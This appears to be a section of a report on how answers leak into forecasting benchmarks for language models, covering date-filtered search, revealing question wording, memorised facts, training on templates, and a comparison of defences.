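A live test keeps answers out of a model's weights, but they can still leak through search results and other material supplied with the question, which Xu et al. treat as a separate source of leakage. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which introduces a live forecasting test called Prophet Arena, calls such tasks "free from data contamination or overfitting", but this is true of the weights and not of the supplied material. The wording of a question can also give away the answer, and a score can rise because a developer practised on questions of the same form. Many tests on fresh data, including LEAF, replay recent months instead of waiting for new outcomes, so they have the weaknesses of any backtest.

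### Search results from after the deadline

A replay usually lets the model search for web pages from before the forecast date. The search for Nihon Hidankyo described earlier showed that a date filter can fail. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions through Google's date filter, using the day the question opened as the limit, and did the same with DuckDuckGo. A language model then graded how much each page revealed about the outcome.

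| Questions with at least one page that gave | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| A strong hint or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A system that reads ten pages instead of a hundred will find fewer leaks. The grades matched human labels on only 76% of 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

El Lahib and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which a Google search had returned the answer. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only leak-free pages (an average of 74 per question), and 0.108 with only the pages that gave a strong hint or the answer (about five per question). Nearly all the apparent benefit of searching on these questions came from leaks. The effect on an average question would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions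 with a leaked answer.

Later information got past the filters in several ways. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a link in the margin to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 revealed the answer because it listed no war. Replaying recent months is safer because pages have had less time to change. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for those from 2025.

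Search results can leak information even when the pages haven't changed, because today's search engine determines which old pages appear. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the pandemic. Similarly, a search for old news about a small drug company might favour articles on the one product that later succeeded. The researchers suggest using a search that only matches words, or one with an older ranking model, but either may be much worse at finding useful material.

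Deleting every updated page can also give a model an unfair advantage. Before its update, an article may have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have read it and might have been misled, but the model never sees it.

If models search and answer before the outcome exists, none of these leaks can occur, but the models can still find false information, because anyone can publish an invented figure before the deadline. A model that relies on such a figure will usually forecast worse, so fabricated pages lower scores rather than inflating them.

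### OracleProto's second filter

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 questions that had resolved between March and September 2026, taken from the archive of FutureX, a live forecasting test. Its search tool accepts only results dated no later than the day before a question resolved. A second language model then reads each result, without seeing the question or its answer, and discards it if it mentions anything later than that day or if the model is unsure.

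Ma and colleagues measured the effect of this second filter by running four models without search, with search and both filters, and with search and only the date limit. Both search conditions used the same saved collection of results. Scores range from 0 to 100, and random guessing scores about 34.

| Model | No search | Both filters | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
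| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the second filter raised scores by 12.7 to 16.4 points. In the main test, which used both filters, the best and worst of 27 model configurations were only 11.0 points apart. So if two groups tested models with different filters, the choice of filter could affect scores more than the choice of model. But some of the increase comes from legitimate evidence, because the second filter discarded nearly 60% of the results, including published schedules and predictions that a forecaster could properly have used.

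Ma and colleagues also checked 10,000 results that had passed both filters. A language model marked 137 (1.37%) as leaks, a rate close to LEAF's. Human reviewers agreed with all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the unmarked results. The four models in the table received about seven results per forecast, so if leaks were independent, roughly 9% of forecasts would have at least one leak among their results.

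Even a filter that blocks every page published after the deadline can still leak the answer if the deadline is too late. The archive listed 8 June as the resolution date for a question about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, so the models could read pages from 7 June, including a report of the result. GPT-5.3 Codex at its low reasoning setting found the report and named all three drivers in each of three attempts. At its default setting, it answered without searching and was wrong every time.

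Questions about official statistics can leak their answers when the underlying data is available before the official figure. Suppose a question asks for a weather station's average temperature in July and resolves when the monthly figure is published on 5 August. Anyone with the daily readings can calculate the answer on 1 August. The deadline for predictions should therefore depend on when the answer first becomes available, rather than on when the official figure is published.

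### Questions whose wording reveals the outcome

A model can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that the question can already be graded. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a tester in 2025 who asks a model to predict, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can know the answer in 2025 only if it is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had a similar flaw.

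A question about share prices can reveal its own answer if a tester collects only questions that have already resolved. Suppose a tester does this in December 2026, and one question asks whether shares in the invented company Tarnwick will close above €70 by the end of 2027. The answer must be yes, because "no" could not be confirmed for another year. To prevent this, a tester should use a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of collection. ForecastBench's data-feed questions meet this condition because each one names a date, and the feed normally publishes a value for that date whatever the answer is.

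Questions written from news reports can also leak their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One generated question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the detail suggests the answer is yes.

Paleka and colleagues measured such clues by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer from the questions alone. It reached up to 80% accuracy on four-option questions from *Are LLMs Prescient?*, where guessing gives 25%. It still got 55% when they generated new questions with a better model and better instructions. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for Metaculus and Manifold, it got 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% from guessing. Any tester can run a small model like this on new questions before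 publishing them, since it takes little compute.

### New questions with old answers

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *AntiLeakBench* that a newly collected question may be about something models have known for years. Their program searches Wikidata, a public database of facts, and keeps a fact only if it changed after a model's training cutoff. For example, Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain and officially joined Inter Miami on 15 July 2023, so one question is which team he plays for. The multiple-choice version includes Paris Saint-Germain as a wrong option. The program excludes facts that changed and then changed back, because the old answer would be correct again.

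Wu and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "strictly contamination-free", as their own example shows. Messi had announced the move in early June, so training data through the end of that month could already have included the answer. The method also depends on the stated training cutoff, which can be too early or too late, as earlier sections showed.

A model can also answer correctly from memorized data if the value hasn't changed since before the model's cutoff, as can happen with a central bank's interest rate. Seasonal series have the same problem. If hotels in a seaside town recorded 41,600 overnight stays in August 2025 and 41,300 in August 2026, a model that has memorized the 2025 figure can repeat it for 2026 and be off by less than 1%.

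Wu and colleagues' rule works well for tests that ask a model to look up a current value, and a tester can drop values that haven't changed since the cutoff. In a forecasting test, dropping unchanged values would leak part of the answer. If the tester kept only the months in which the central bank changed its rate, a model that knew this could rule out "unchanged". It is better to keep every question and report how much the model improves on a forecast that repeats the last value or the figure from a year earlier.

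### Old rounds as training data

Developers can train later models on the questions, forecasts and outcomes that ForecastBench publishes. In *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models in a similar way, using resolved questions from a set of 12,378 on the prediction site Manifold. They had Kimi K2.5 research and answer questions, with searches limited to at least three days before each question resolved, and trained the smaller models on records of this work. In a sample of 200 records, 88.5% were free of leaks, compared with 7.0% when searches had no date limit.

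This is a legitimate way to train a forecaster, and Cai and colleagues used only questions that had resolved before their test period. But testing the model on the same round it trained on would be unfair, even if the test left out the exact training questions. For example, a model trained on a question that reveals Tarnwick's closing price for 30 June can make a good estimate of the price on 15 June, which may be the answer to another question.

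A tester who wants quick results can use only questions that resolved between a model's training cutoff and today. Paleka and colleagues found that this period is shrinking, because developers release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them sooner. If developers begin updating their models' knowledge continuously, the period may disappear, and testers would have to wait for new outcomes.

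### Models that change without a new name

Testers usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, so they can't see whether the developer has changed the weights, added a search tool or edited the hidden instructions that accompany every question. Paleka and colleagues cite a published copy of the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app, which reportedly included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Instructions like these can give a model knowledge of events after its cutoff even if its weights are unchanged. Testers can avoid this particular problem by using the developer's programming interface, which doesn't add the app's instructions.

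Developers normally don't change a released model's weights, but outsiders can't verify this. Ma and colleagues combined results from 45 runs and acknowledge that they can't tell from their records whether a developer updated a model between runs.

An unannounced model update can distort comparisons over time, although it can't leak an outcome into a forecast that the tester has already recorded. For example, if a developer quietly improved one of the standard models that ForecastBench uses to estimate difficulty, later questions would look easier than they were, and new models would get too little credit.

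With an open model, the tester can keep a copy of the weights and check before each round that its hash hasn't changed. With a closed model, the tester can regularly ask the same few questions about recent figures, with search turned off. If the model couldn't give April's inflation rate in June but gives it correctly in July, the model or the system around it has changed.

### Practice on public templates

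As Good Judgment pointed out, developers can train on ForecastBench's public question templates. For example, they could take 14 years of readings from 52 French weather stations and ask for every day whether it would be warmer a week later. That gives about 265,000 questions with known answers.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue that training a model for the type of task in a test is "not a malpractice", unlike training on the test questions themselves. Developers want their models to be good at useful tasks, so it makes sense to train for them, just as human weather forecasters study past weather.

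Training on questions similar to those in a test can make comparisons between models misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After adjusting for the amount of computation used in training, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave all the models the same additional training on similar questions, and the differences disappeared. When they gave this training only to a group of older models, those models outscored copies without it by about as much as the newer models had outscored the older ones. Most of the apparent progress had come from better preparation for this type of question.

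Practice on old weather data reveals nothing about next Sunday's temperature beyond what the public climate record shows, so it isn't contamination in any useful sense. But if only one of two developers gave its model this practice, a comparison of their models partly measures the effect of that practice.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends training every model on the same practice questions before testing it. Data feeds make this easier than usual because a tester can generate practice questions from them with little effort. However, a tester can't retrain a commercial model unless its developer offers this as a service. A simpler check is to change the questions slightly, for example by using Portuguese weather stations or asking whether the later day will be at least 2 °C warmer. If a model's lead disappears, the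 lead probably came more from familiarity with the question template than from skill at predicting the weather.

### Test scores and real forecasting

Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that a good score on current forecasting tests carries over to forecasting in general. One reason is the choice of topics, since answering ForecastBench's data-feed questions is more like extending a time series than making broad judgements about world events. Another is that testers want answers within weeks, and a model that forecasts well a week ahead may not do so a year ahead.

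The less useful forecaster can also get the better Brier score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance each. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and gets an average score of 0.125. Another reduces the error on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 but gives 5% for every rare event, and gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. If the rare events were floods, most people would prefer the first forecaster. Reporting separate scores for common and rare events, and for each feed and time horizon, would show the difference.

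A model with search can also get a good score by copying a market's probability or a weather service's forecast. For market questions, Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much each model improves on it.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording forecasts before the outcome exists | Remembering the outcome or finding it by search | Practice on templates, copied forecasts | Waiting for results |
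| Saved web pages | Changes to pages after the tester saved them | Newer models' memory of the outcomes | Models can read only what the tester saved |
| Date limit and content filter | Most later information in search results | A few leaks, memory of the outcomes | Loss of useful evidence |
| No search | Leaks through search results | Memory of the outcomes | Models lack current information |
| Hidden templates | Practice on the exact form of the questions | Memory and search leaks in a replay | Outsiders can't check the questions in advance |

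Saved pages allow the largest repeatable tests. The newest collection from FutureSearch has 2,386 resolved questions, 371 of them with numerical answers. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects that such collections prevent models from using the live web normally. Saved collections can also keep some of the bias in search results. According to El Lahib and colleagues, FutureSearch's original system used Google's current ranking to choose among its saved pages.

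OracleProto keeps access to the open web and saves each model's searches and their results, so others can inspect what a model read. But if a new model searches for something else, its results come from the web as it is that day.

Disabling search is simple, but it can turn a forecasting test into a test of how recent a model's training data is. It also doesn't guarantee that no answers leak, because testers can't rule out that a commercial model retrieves information on its developer's servers without disclosing it.

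Templates need to stay hidden only until the models have answered. A tester could introduce a few new ones in each round, record the forecasts before the outcomes exist, and publish the templates with the results. Outsiders could then check every question, and no developer could have practised on the new ones.
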